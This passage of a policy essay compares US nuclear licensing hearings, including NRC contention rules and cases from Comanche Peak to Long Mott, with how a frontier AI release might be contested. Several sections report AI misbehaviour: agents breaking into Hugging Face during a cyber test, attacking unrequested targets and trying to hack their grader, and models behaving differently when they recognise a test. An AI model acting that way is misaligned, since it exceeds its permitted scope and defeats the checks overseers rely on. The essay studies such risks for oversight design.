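The NRC also took entire subjects out of hearings. In 1982 it stopped boards from considering, at the operating licence stage, whether anyone needed the plant's electricity or whether another source would be better. A reasonable argument for this was that a company is unlikely to abandon a finished reactor for a coal plant. In the same year the NRC stopped examining whether electric utilities could afford their reactors. An appeals court rejected that change in 1984 because the agency's reasons did not support it. The NRC then adopted a narrower version that still required the financial review for construction permits.

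The courts put one limit on this approach. The NRC had tried to keep the results of emergency drills out of licensing hearings, although it relied on them when deciding whether to issue a licence. In 1984, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an appeals court ruled that the right to a hearing covers every issue material to the agency's decision.

### Evidence before admission, 1989

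Until 1989 an intervenor had to give reasons for a contention but did not need evidence for it. In a case about Allens Creek, a plant planned near Houston, a petitioner contended that farming seaweed at sea for fuel would harm the environment less than a reactor would. The licensing board rejected the contention, but the NRC's appeal board reversed that decision in 1980 because a petitioner did not have to prove anything at that stage. The applicant then submitted evidence against the idea, and the petitioner lost without a hearing.

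The industry could cite this case to show how little it took to make a company pay for experts and lawyers. Challengers could reply that the board had got rid of a weak contention quite easily under the old rules.

The NRC's rule of August 1989 required petitioners to support each contention up front by stating the facts or expert opinions behind it and naming the documents they would rely on. They also had to show a genuine dispute with the applicant by pointing to the part of the application that was wrong or to something it should have contained. Even a well-supported contention would fail if proving it could not affect the outcome.

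The NRC explained that a petitioner did not have to prove its case in advance, and that a single fact or opinion could be enough. But the petitioner had to find that fact or opinion before it could use discovery. The same rule made intervenors give the board a plan for each cross-examination and stopped them from appealing on issues another party had raised.

UCS challenged the rule in court. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act promised a hearing on every material issue, and that some issues would emerge only when the NRC's staff published their review, after the deadline for contentions. In 1990 the appeals court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the Act gives people a hearing but lets the NRC decide how they must request one, and that the NRC could admit a late contention if it was based on new information. The court left open a later challenge if the NRC used its lateness rules to exclude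 an issue that nobody could have raised earlier.

The decision followed the Supreme Court's approach in a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee plant. The justices held that courts could not make an agency use more procedures than the law required. They also said that intervenors had to make their position clear when they took part, and could not just hint at a subject and later complain that the agency had ignored it.

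It is hard to know how many good cases the 1989 rule has excluded, because nobody investigates a contention that a board rejects. The rule might have excluded a case like Comanche Peak. The board admitted the contention about the plant's quality assurance in 1980, but the two engineers who produced the most damaging evidence did not come forward until 1982. If the board had demanded facts or expert opinion on the pipe supports in 1980, the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE) would have had little to offer.

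A challenger with enough money can satisfy the test repeatedly. Boards admitted nearly 300 contentions on Yucca Mountain, most of them from the state of Nevada, which had spent years preparing with its own lawyers and scientists. Whether petitioners pass the test therefore depends on both the strength of their case and how much they can afford to spend before they file.

### Disclosure and judges' questions, 2004

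By the late 1990s the NRC expected a wave of applications to renew the licences of old reactors. In 1998 the commissioners adopted a new policy statement, which the NRC later described as guidance to boards on managing cases and finishing them on time. They applied it strictly in the first renewal case, at Calvert Cliffs, allowing extensions only in "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". The National Whistleblower Center missed the deadline for its contentions and was denied a hearing. An appeals court first ruled that the NRC had changed its standard unlawfully, then withdrew that decision and ruled for the agency in 2000.

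The 2004 rule changed the hearing itself. The agency expected many more cases, on new plants and waste stores as well as renewals, according to NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), which reviews the earlier reforms. For most reactor cases, the changes were:

| Step | Before 2004 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing contentions | Some time after the request for a hearing | With the request, normally within 60 days of the notice |
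| Getting documents | Written questions, demands for papers and depositions | Each party must disclose relevant papers and its experts' opinions |
| Questioning witnesses | Parties cross-examine | Judges ask the questions, and parties can suggest some |
| Cross-examination | Normal practice | Only if the board finds it necessary for an adequate record |

Boards kept the older, trial-like procedure for disputes that depend on an eyewitness's honesty or someone's motives. Under these rules, CASE could probably still have cross-examined managers accused of harassing inspectors at Comanche Peak, but judges would probably have asked most of the questions about the pipe supports.

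Automatic disclosure helps poorly funded intervenors because they no longer have to know exactly which documents to request. It also spares all parties long lists of written questions. But it doesn't let a lawyer follow up a vague answer, as a deposition does. The shorter deadline for contentions clearly hurt challengers, who now had about two months to read the application, find an expert and draft everything.

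The Citizens Awareness Network, a New England group, challenged the rule in court along with several others, and a number of state attorneys general supported them. The challengers argued that the Atomic Energy Act required a formal hearing, which had to include discovery and cross-examination. The appeals court in Boston rejected the challenge in December 2004. It did not decide whether the Act required a formal hearing, because it found that the new procedure would qualify as one. The general law on agency hearings contains no provision for discovery, and it guarantees only the cross-examination needed for a "full and true disclosure of the facts".

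The NRC had assured the court that boards would allow cross-examination whenever necessary. The judges warned that the agency could expect another challenge if it did not keep to that assurance. One judge criticised the NRC for spending so much effort arguing that formal hearings were unnecessary when its new rules met the formal standard anyway.

The renewal of the Oyster Creek licence in New Jersey was an early test. Rust had thinned part of the steel shell around the reactor in the 1980s. In 2006 a board admitted local groups' contention that the owner's plan included no further thickness measurements in the worst area. The owner promised to take some, so the contention no longer applied. The groups then filed a new one, arguing that measurements every four years were too infrequent, and the board admitted that too.

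The hearing took two days in September 2007. By the company's calculations, the thinnest section averaged 0.800 inches and needed to be at least 0.736 inches. The dispute was about this margin of 0.064 inches. The board ruled for the company, but one judge wanted a more detailed analysis of the shell's strength before the renewed licence began. The plant got its renewal in 2009.

The 2004 procedure worked fairly well in this case. The groups had a lawyer and a corrosion expert, the question was narrow, and the challenge led to more inspections even though the groups lost. It is much less certain that two days of questions from judges would have uncovered disagreements among scientists like those that emerged in the 1972 emergency cooling hearings.

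Applicants weren't satisfied either. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls the hearing process that remained after the 2004 reform "formalistic, lengthy and costly". Orrick complains of long disputes over issues that made little difference to health, safety or the environment.

### Today's test for a contention

To get a hearing, a petitioner needs standing and at least one admissible contention. A contention has to meet six requirements:

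1. It must state a specific issue of law or fact. "The reactor is unsafe" is too vague.
2. It must briefly explain the basis for the challenge.
3. It must fall within the scope of the case. A petition about a licence renewal, for instance, cannot reopen the original choice of site.
4. It must be material to a finding that the NRC has to make.
5. It must give supporting facts or expert opinions, with references.
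6. It must show a genuine dispute with a particular part of the application, or identify something that is missing from it.

A board rejects a contention that fails any one of these. It can also admit part of a contention or rewrite it more narrowly. The commissioners have called the test "strict by design", as Long Mott Energy (2026) reminded them in an August filing.

That company, a subsidiary of Dow, wants to build four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. Each would produce 80 megawatts of electricity, according to Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow’s Long Mott application* (2026). A local environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, asked for a hearing on 11 August 2025, two months after the NRC's notice. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled on the request on 22 January 2026, in its *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention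 Petition)* (2026), after a federal government shutdown had stopped the case for 43 days.

Waterkeeper proposed five contentions:

| Contention | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The "functional containment", barriers that would do the job of a conventional containment building, did not comply with the rules | Rejected |
| 2. The analysis of those barriers left out accidents worse than the plant's design basis | Withdrawn |
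| 3. The company had not shown that it could pay to build and run the plant | Admitted in part |
| 4. The application understated the plant's environmental effects | Rejected |
| 5. A safety challenge based on non-public information | Rejected |

One part of the first contention concerned fuel tests that the company planned to run later. According to the company, Waterkeeper quoted two regulations, asserted that the application did not meet them, and added two sentences of explanation. The company has a stake in the dispute, but if its account is accurate, the challenge was weak on the fifth and sixth requirements. The petitioner has to explain what the regulation demands and why the application doesn't meet it.

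The financial contention was material because the NRC must decide whether an applicant is financially qualified. Long Mott Energy had asked the NRC to exempt it from the usual financial rule for reactors and apply the standard for nuclear materials licences instead. The board split the dispute into Contention 3A, on whether the company qualified for the exemption, and Contention 3B, on whether it met the alternative standard. At a hearing in May, the board narrowed 3B to one factual question, whether a federal award covered at least half the cost of construction.

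Nobody answered that question at a full hearing. On 3 March, 40 days after the board's ruling, the company added new financial information to its application. It then argued that Waterkeeper was disputing an outdated version of the application. The board dismissed Contention 3A on 20 March and Contention 3B on 25 June. It also rejected Waterkeeper's attempts to amend its contentions and add new ones, and closed the case.

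On 7 August the commissioners dismissed the company's appeal against the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's January ruling, because both admitted contentions had since been dismissed. Waterkeeper had by then asked the commissioners to review the dismissal of the contentions, and the company urged them to refuse.

There is a good argument for this result, because a hearing is supposed to make sure the application is adequate, and once the applicant fills a gap, there is no point in a trial about it. Waterkeeper probably deserves some credit for the extra financial information. The company also added material on fuel testing, waste storage and flooding while the petition was pending, though the NRC's staff may have wanted that anyway.

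But ending a dispute this way means a challenger has to keep responding to a changing application. In September 2025 the NRC's staff thought that narrow parts of three contentions deserved a hearing, but in December they told the board that they had changed their position after reading the company's supplements. To contest each supplement, Waterkeeper had to write a new challenge based on information that was new and materially different. Objectors at Sizewell B had also faced a changing design, but they could question the engineers about it.

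### The reforms of 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to finish hearings on some new reactors within two years of accepting an application. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to make final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on licence extensions within a year. The NRC said in its March 2026 proposal that its existing hearing timetable would usually exceed the president's deadlines "by a significant margin". Under the new deadlines, a hearing that used to finish while the staff were still working, or while a company was still building, could become the slowest part of the process.

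The NRC started with the mandatory hearings, which it must hold even when nobody objects. These used to come at the end of a review, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains. In April the NRC published *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that removed detailed requirements for these hearings, and in June it turned them into early public meetings. Morgan Lewis, which represents Long Mott Energy, described this as part of a "deregulatory sprint".

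The rule on contested hearings followed on 3 November and applies to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December on. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors, reports three tracks, each timed from the notice to the board's decision. The standard track, for complex cases such as a new reactor without an approved design, should take 262 days. The focused track, which covers most licence renewals, should take 217 days. The expedited track, for cases such as small increases in a reactor's power, should take 147 to 162 days.

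The two longer timetables break down like this, with the time for answers and replies worked out by subtraction:

| Stage | Standard | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a hearing | 60 days | 45 days |
| Answers and replies | 32 days | 32 days |
| Ruling on the request | 35 days | 30 days |
| Hearing and initial decision | 135 days | 110 days |
| Total | 262 days | 217 days |

Boards can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". The NRC's old timetable allowed about nine months for the hearing stage, up to the board's initial decision, but on average it took substantially longer.

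Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. Boards used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their review, but now they must begin as soon as they admit a contention, with exceptions for cases such as when the staff cannot yet take a position. The agency has also ended the presumption that a hearing will be oral, and it no longer requires parties to disclose most internal text and voice messages. Yucca Mountain's scientists put their most damaging remarks in e-mails. Engineers who would have sent an e-mail in 1998 may well send a text now, so similar remarks might not be disclosed.

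The final rule was more favorable to challengers than the March proposal. According to Gayed, the NRC dropped a plan to decide standing and contentions in separate rounds, and another that would have made petitioners submit more of their evidence at the start. It added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines and still let people represent themselves without a lawyer. It did not change the six requirements for a contention. Gayed, who was recommending a nuclear company's shares, thought the agency had written the rule to survive a lawsuit.

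The NRC expects about 15 cases a year to attract a hearing request. It expects boards to grant about 60 per cent of the requests, or nine a year, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The test is harder to pass than the 60 per cent makes it look, because a board grants a request if it admits even part of one contention, as at Long Mott. The agency estimates that everyone's combined spending on contested cases will fall from $59.9 million a year to $46.5 million. The saving of $13.4 million is small for an industry whose reactors cost billions, so the main benefit to applicants is the time saved.

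Applicants' lawyers welcomed the reform. The law firm Pillsbury, which has represented nuclear companies since the AEC era, told the NRC that it applauded the agency's efforts. According to Newsroom America, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the final rule "preserves public participation" while making hearings more efficient.

Intervenors have often found their best questions in the staff's safety evaluation, but boards may now decide a contention before that evaluation exists. Anyone who finds a problem in the finished evaluation can still file a new contention but must show good cause for filing late. The March proposal allowed enough time for a second round of hearings within the president's deadlines, but after a set date, petitioners would have to meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed case.

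An early hearing also has an advantage for challengers, because a company can change a design more cheaply before the staff have approved it. The tighter timetable might have helped Waterkeeper. If the NRC had put Long Mott on the standard track, the board's decision would have been due on 27 February 2026, not counting the shutdown. That was four days before the company filed the financial information that ended the case.

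## What contesting a frontier AI release would require

Waterkeeper lost at Long Mott, but it had an application to read, a public notice that started the filing period, and a board that had to rule on its petition. Someone in the United States who wanted to contest the release of a frontier AI model in late 2026 had none of these.

### Looking for a decision to contest

The closest thing to an American licence for AI models is in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies will run classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and set the threshold at which a model counts as "covered", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.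 An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and J. Benton Heath, a law professor, argued on Just Security that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials agreed in July. Conner had already concluded in the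 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the result as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

Officials can control releases in this way without making a decision that someone else can challenge. American courts mostly review final actions by agencies, and a request that a company accepts probably isn't one. An outsider who wants a model held back has an even harder task, because courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to act since the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney*. The June export controls were a definite act, but even Anthropic would have had trouble contesting them, because Congress exempted the main export control law, passed in 2018, from the usual rules on hearings and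 court review.

The rules for the voluntary reviews are secret. The administration finished its framework around 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested it that month and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). These were the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

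The government argued that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security. That may be true of the hacking tests, but it is harder to believe of the whole framework, because *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big AI companies have already read it. Because the framework is secret, a challenger doesn't know what standard a model has to meet. An NRC contention has to dispute a finding the agency must make, so nobody can write one without knowing what the required findings are.

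State and European laws are public, but they mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and copies many of its duties, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows. The EU's AI Act gives officials more power:

| | What the developer must do | Can officials stop a release? | What can an outsider do? |
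|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Nothing, formally | Yes in practice, through export controls | Request documents |
| California | Publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and report serious incidents | No, but the attorney general can seek fines | Read the documents |
| New York | Much the same, under a new state office that can write further rules | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Read the documents and comment on proposed rules |
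| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Businesses that build on a model can complain, and an official scientific panel can send a formal warning |

The European system comes nearest to a nuclear licence because the Commission can take a model off the market. But developers don't need its approval before a release, so there may be no decision for an outsider to contest. New York's power to write rules may give challengers more opportunity. The 1972 emergency cooling hearing was also about a general rule, and challengers there influenced the standard for every reactor.

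Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed something closer to licensing. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments by the developer, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on using new models to build better ones, and control over the industry's pace. Under his proposal, officials could block the training or release of a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions so that they are not made secretively (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

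This would create a decision to contest, but the five principles give outsiders no right to a hearing. They would most obviously protect a developer whose model the government wants to block. To help objectors too, the law would have to require officials to announce that a model was under review, publish the standard and give reasons for allowing the model's release.

Congress could also create a weaker process than Amodei wants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could proceed if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Under that proposal, the release could go ahead even if a challenger proved that a test was inadequate.

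### Standing without a 50-mile circle

The NRC's 50-mile presumption makes sense because a radioactive release would be most dangerous nearby. But an AI model released in San Francisco could help someone attack a hospital's computers in Leeds. Almost everyone would have standing if it depended on living within reach of the harm, and almost nobody would if they had to show a particular danger to themselves.

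One solution is to let groups sue on behalf of many people who each face a small risk. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council to challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. By one estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer, so two or three of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop it. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court ruled that another group could not rely on this kind of calculation and had to identify particular members who would be harmed.

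Congress could allow the calculation in agency hearings, but for AI someone would first have to estimate the risk per person, and the only detailed estimate might be the developer's own. For the same reason, the Calvert Cliffs board refused to make standing depend on the applicant's estimate. Germany avoids the problem in environmental cases by letting officially recognised associations sue without showing that their own rights are at stake. A similar system for AI would be simple to run, though the government would decide which associations qualified.

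A regulator could also admit people for what they can contribute. The NRC's six Pebble Springs factors include how much a petitioner would help to develop a sound record, which would favour a security researcher over a worried neighbour. This suits AI better than a test of injury, since expertise is scarce and how near someone lives matters little. But the NRC now admits people under these factors only when someone else has already qualified for a hearing, and an AI regulator that copied this restriction might never admit anyone.

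The third possibility is an appointed public advocate. Many American states have a consumer advocate who argues against electricity companies' requests to raise prices. Since 2015, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy. Such an advocate would have a budget, could read secret files and would not have to prove an injury. But the advocate may avoid offending the government that appointed them, or come to think like the specialists they deal with every day.

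The best arrangement is probably to appoint an advocate in every case and let the regulator admit experts at its discretion. The advocate would ensure that someone always examined the developer's argument, and the experts could raise points that the advocate missed or chose not to pursue. Without the experts, the advocate would be too easy to capture, and relying only on discretionary admission would bring back the funding problem at Sizewell B.

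### What a challenger could see

AI developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and some publish risk reports that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. But Amodei admitted in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as a concession that a long report isn't necessarily complete. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but a regulator can demand the evidence behind them.

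Outside evaluators see more than the public does. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but published its disagreements with parts of the argument. In August 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test the month before. According to Ball, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored them.

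An investigation like that can uncover the kind of detail that intervenors once obtained through discovery. But a company that invites an evaluator can usually decide what to show it, and nobody could question OpenAI's engineers under oath about what METR found. After this and similar incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants incident reporting to be mandatory for companies and officials to have the power to investigate incidents.

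Amodei's proposal to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees would go further, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. The citizens' group CASE got similar access to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in its settlement, but gave up its power to keep the plant shut. An embedded evaluator would likewise have access but little power to stop a release, unless a regulator had to consider its objections first.

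Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its model can't give a beginner useful help with making a dangerous virus. Its argument is that the model refuses such requests, and its evidence is a test in which the model refused 99 per cent of them. A challenger would want the transcripts of the other 1 per cent, any earlier tests with worse results, and the messages in which staff decided what counted as a refusal. The challenger might then ask whether a patient user could get past the refusals by asking 100 times. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent.

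A challenger to an AI release could test the model itself, which no challenger could do with a reactor. At Indian Point, intervenors without their own risk study had to rely on the owners' figures. With enough computing power and early access, an AI challenger could produce its own figures within days. The results might still mislead, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse a model. A challenger could object to an obvious omission, but would have few accepted methods for showing how much it mattered.

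### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Trade secrets are the easier problem. A developer would not want rivals to learn how it trained a model, but nuclear companies had similar worries, and licensing boards addressed them with protective orders. Similar orders should work for most of an AI company's files.

Details need tighter rules if a single reader could hurt people by leaking them. Examples include a working method for getting a model to design a weapon and the plan for protecting the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant against sabotage. In the Diablo Canyon case, the board allowed a qualified expert to see the relevant parts of the plan. An AI regulator could do the same, though it might struggle to find experts who don't work for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to join one.

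Someone also has to check whether the material withheld is really secret. New York will let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their reports if they justify the cuts and keep records, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That would at least let an official compare the redacted and full versions. In the Protect Democracy case, the government had to list every record it withheld and give its grounds, as parties did for Yucca Mountain. A judge can now review them. An AI hearing would need the same kind of list at the start, before the developer or the government could treat a whole safety case as classified.

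### Insiders at AI companies

Challengers would also need people who know what to ask for, as the former General Electric engineers did. OpenAI used to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition that May after Vox reported on it. Like the General Electric engineers, who had set up their own consultancy, Kokotajlo went on to found an organisation, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and criticism of AI companies' plans.

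OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said one reason was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security, but the company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Even if he was right, the law might not have helped him. As 13 current and former AI company employees pointed out in an open letter that June, whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many dangerous things an AI company could do were not illegal.

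California's 2026 law partly fixed this by barring frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers who sue over retaliation face the same test as nuclear workers do under federal law.

But this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Mark Walsh, who found the faulty pipe supports at Comanche Peak, was a design engineer. His counterpart at an AI company, perhaps someone who prepares training data, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protection also doesn't cover talking to a journalist, which is how the four engineers of 1976 publicized their concerns. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August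 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law in May 2025, but Stanton reports that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled.

An AI company employee who comes forward also has no hearing at which to testify. The evidence from Walsh and his colleague Jack Doyle mattered so much because a board could refuse to license the plant based on it. Someone who reports a danger to California's attorney general has to hope that the office has staff who can understand it.

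### The argument over adversarial review

Few writers on AI make a direct comparison with nuclear licensing hearings, and they more often borrow other parts of nuclear regulation. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, point to two research teams that adapted risk assessment methods from nuclear power and aviation. The arguments for and against letting opponents contest a safety case therefore come mostly from writers discussing slightly different questions.

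The proposal closest to a hearing is in *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI. It recommends that regulators also consider a "risk case", an argument by someone other than the developer that the model is too dangerous, and compares this to putting the model on trial. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had earlier warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The emergency cooling hearings support both the proposal and the warning, because the public learned how many of the AEC's own researchers had doubts only through opponents' questions.

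The Center for American Progress wants court review for a different reason. It doesn't trust the government, and fears that officials could punish a company they dislike or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It therefore wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn the restriction. These safeguards would help a developer fight an unfair ban, but would do much less for someone who thinks officials approved a model too easily, which is what most nuclear challengers thought about reactors.

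On the other side, the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Caputo (2026) gives a more careful version of this worry in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He thinks decades of added procedure have made American government slower and harder to understand. His example is a limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation to change. Some legal scholars would even exempt AI regulators from parts of the ordinary procedure.

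Caputo's example is a stronger argument against unlimited comment than against adversarial review, because a board that hears three well-supported contentions doesn't have to read 700,000 letters. He also expects AI to let courts and the public search huge records much more cheaply. That could help a small group like CASE more than a company that already has plenty of lawyers, though the company could use the same tools to produce more documents.

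Another option is to give the job to independent investigators, without involving opponents. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier companies, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The economist John Kay wanted something similar after Sizewell B. Such a team could run its own tests and would not depend on opponents raising money. But it could share the blind spots of the officials who employ it, as the NRC's staff did when they accepted valves at Indian Point 3 that they knew did not meet the rules. Opponents would be most useful for checking the investigators' work.

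The hardest objection is that the science may be too immature for a hearing to settle anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports government power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risks. When experts disagree and neither side can prove its case, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. That burden counted against Commonwealth Edison at Byron and against the objectors in the radiation dispute at Windscale.

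American free speech law might decide who has the burden of proof when an AI release is contested. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case and to get a quick decision from a court. If that rule applied to AI models, a board could not refuse a release just because the developer had failed to show that the model was safe.

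Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than judge each model's safety case. Such a limit would control risk only crudely, since a company might build something dangerous while staying under it. But it would be easier for outsiders to enforce, just as the evacuation plans at Indian Point were easier to challenge than the risk study. An outsider with access to a company's records could show that it had exceeded the limit without having to prove that its model was too dangerous.

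## Whether hearings could keep pace with AI releases

A hearing on an AI model would be of little use if the developer had already replaced the model by the time the board ruled. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. Most nuclear procedures took longer than that. The NRC figures below are the targets in its 2026 rule, as Gayed reports them:

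| Procedure | Calendar days | Multiple of 153 days |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale, opening to close | 143 | 0.9 |
| Windscale, opening to report | 226 | 1.5 |
| Sizewell B, opening to close | About 790 | 5.2 |
| Sizewell C, examination only | About 183 | 1.2 |
| Sizewell C, opening to decision | About 460 | 3.0 |
| NRC expedited track | 147 to 162 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| NRC focused track | 217 | 1.4 |
| NRC standard track | 262 | 1.7 |

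The NRC's expedited track comes close to keeping pace with AI releases, but it is for small changes to operating plants. A new and more capable model is more like a reactor without an approved design, which would go on the standard track.

Other developers' release intervals vary a lot. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed 97 days later, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 238 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard track is longer than any of these intervals.

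Testing before release takes much less time than a hearing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers now had only days for testing. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release. The 30 days that the US government can get under the June 2026 order are about a fifth as long as the NRC's shortest track.

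However, a hearing can last longer than the gap between releases without creating a backlog. If five companies each released a model every 153 days, a regulator would have about 12 cases a year, fewer than the 15 hearing requests the NRC expects each year. At 262 days per case, eight or nine would be open at once. Each company would still release a model every 153 days. The delay to each model is a bigger difficulty than the number of cases, because if each hearing began when a model was ready, the public would get the model almost nine months later.

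To avoid that delay, the hearing would have to start before the model was ready. For a decision on Fable 5.2 by 9 November, the standard track would have required notice on 20 February. The expedited track would have required notice between 31 May and 15 June, around the time Fable 5 launched.

### Approving a safety argument once

A regulator could save time by hearing the general part of a developer's safety case once and then checking only whether each new model fits it. The NRC created a similar procedure for reactors, called design certification, in April 1989, alongside the combined licence (NRC 2016). A manufacturer submits a standard reactor design, and if the NRC approves it, the agency adopts the approval as a rule. Companies can then build the design at different sites without defending it again at each one.

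An AI developer's general argument might cover how it tests for dangerous abilities, which results trigger extra safeguards, and how it checks that the safeguards work. A two-year approval would cover four or five releases at Anthropic's recent pace. The arrangement would also be fairer to the public than it is to a reactor's future neighbours, because an AI model has no site, so everyone would know from the start that the approval concerned them.

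Certification itself is slow, though. The NRC took nine years, from 2005 to 2014, to certify General Electric's ESBWR design. The agency's *Generic Schedules* now allows 18 months for the safety evaluation, which is still more than three times the gap between Fable models. Outsiders can comment on a certification but have no right to a trial-like hearing on it, so an AI version would need to add that right.

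How long an approval stayed valid would depend on the argument it rested on. Clymer and his colleagues, who proposed the "risk case", distinguish between arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe and arguing that controls would stop it. An argument from inability fails once a new model gains the ability. An argument from controls can last longer, but a more capable model may be better at evading them. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form, so a board that approved an argument for several years might be approving methods that specialists were about to abandon.

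A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 also avoids repeat reviews by letting a company rely on an earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. An AI regulator could similarly accept the results of the government's own tests. But those tests are classified, so challengers would not have seen the process that produced the main evidence for the model.

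### Challenging the rules

Challengers could also dispute the rules that apply to all models instead of contesting individual ones, as happened with reactors in the emergency core cooling hearings. Anyone can ask the NRC to change one of its rules, and a court can review a refusal.

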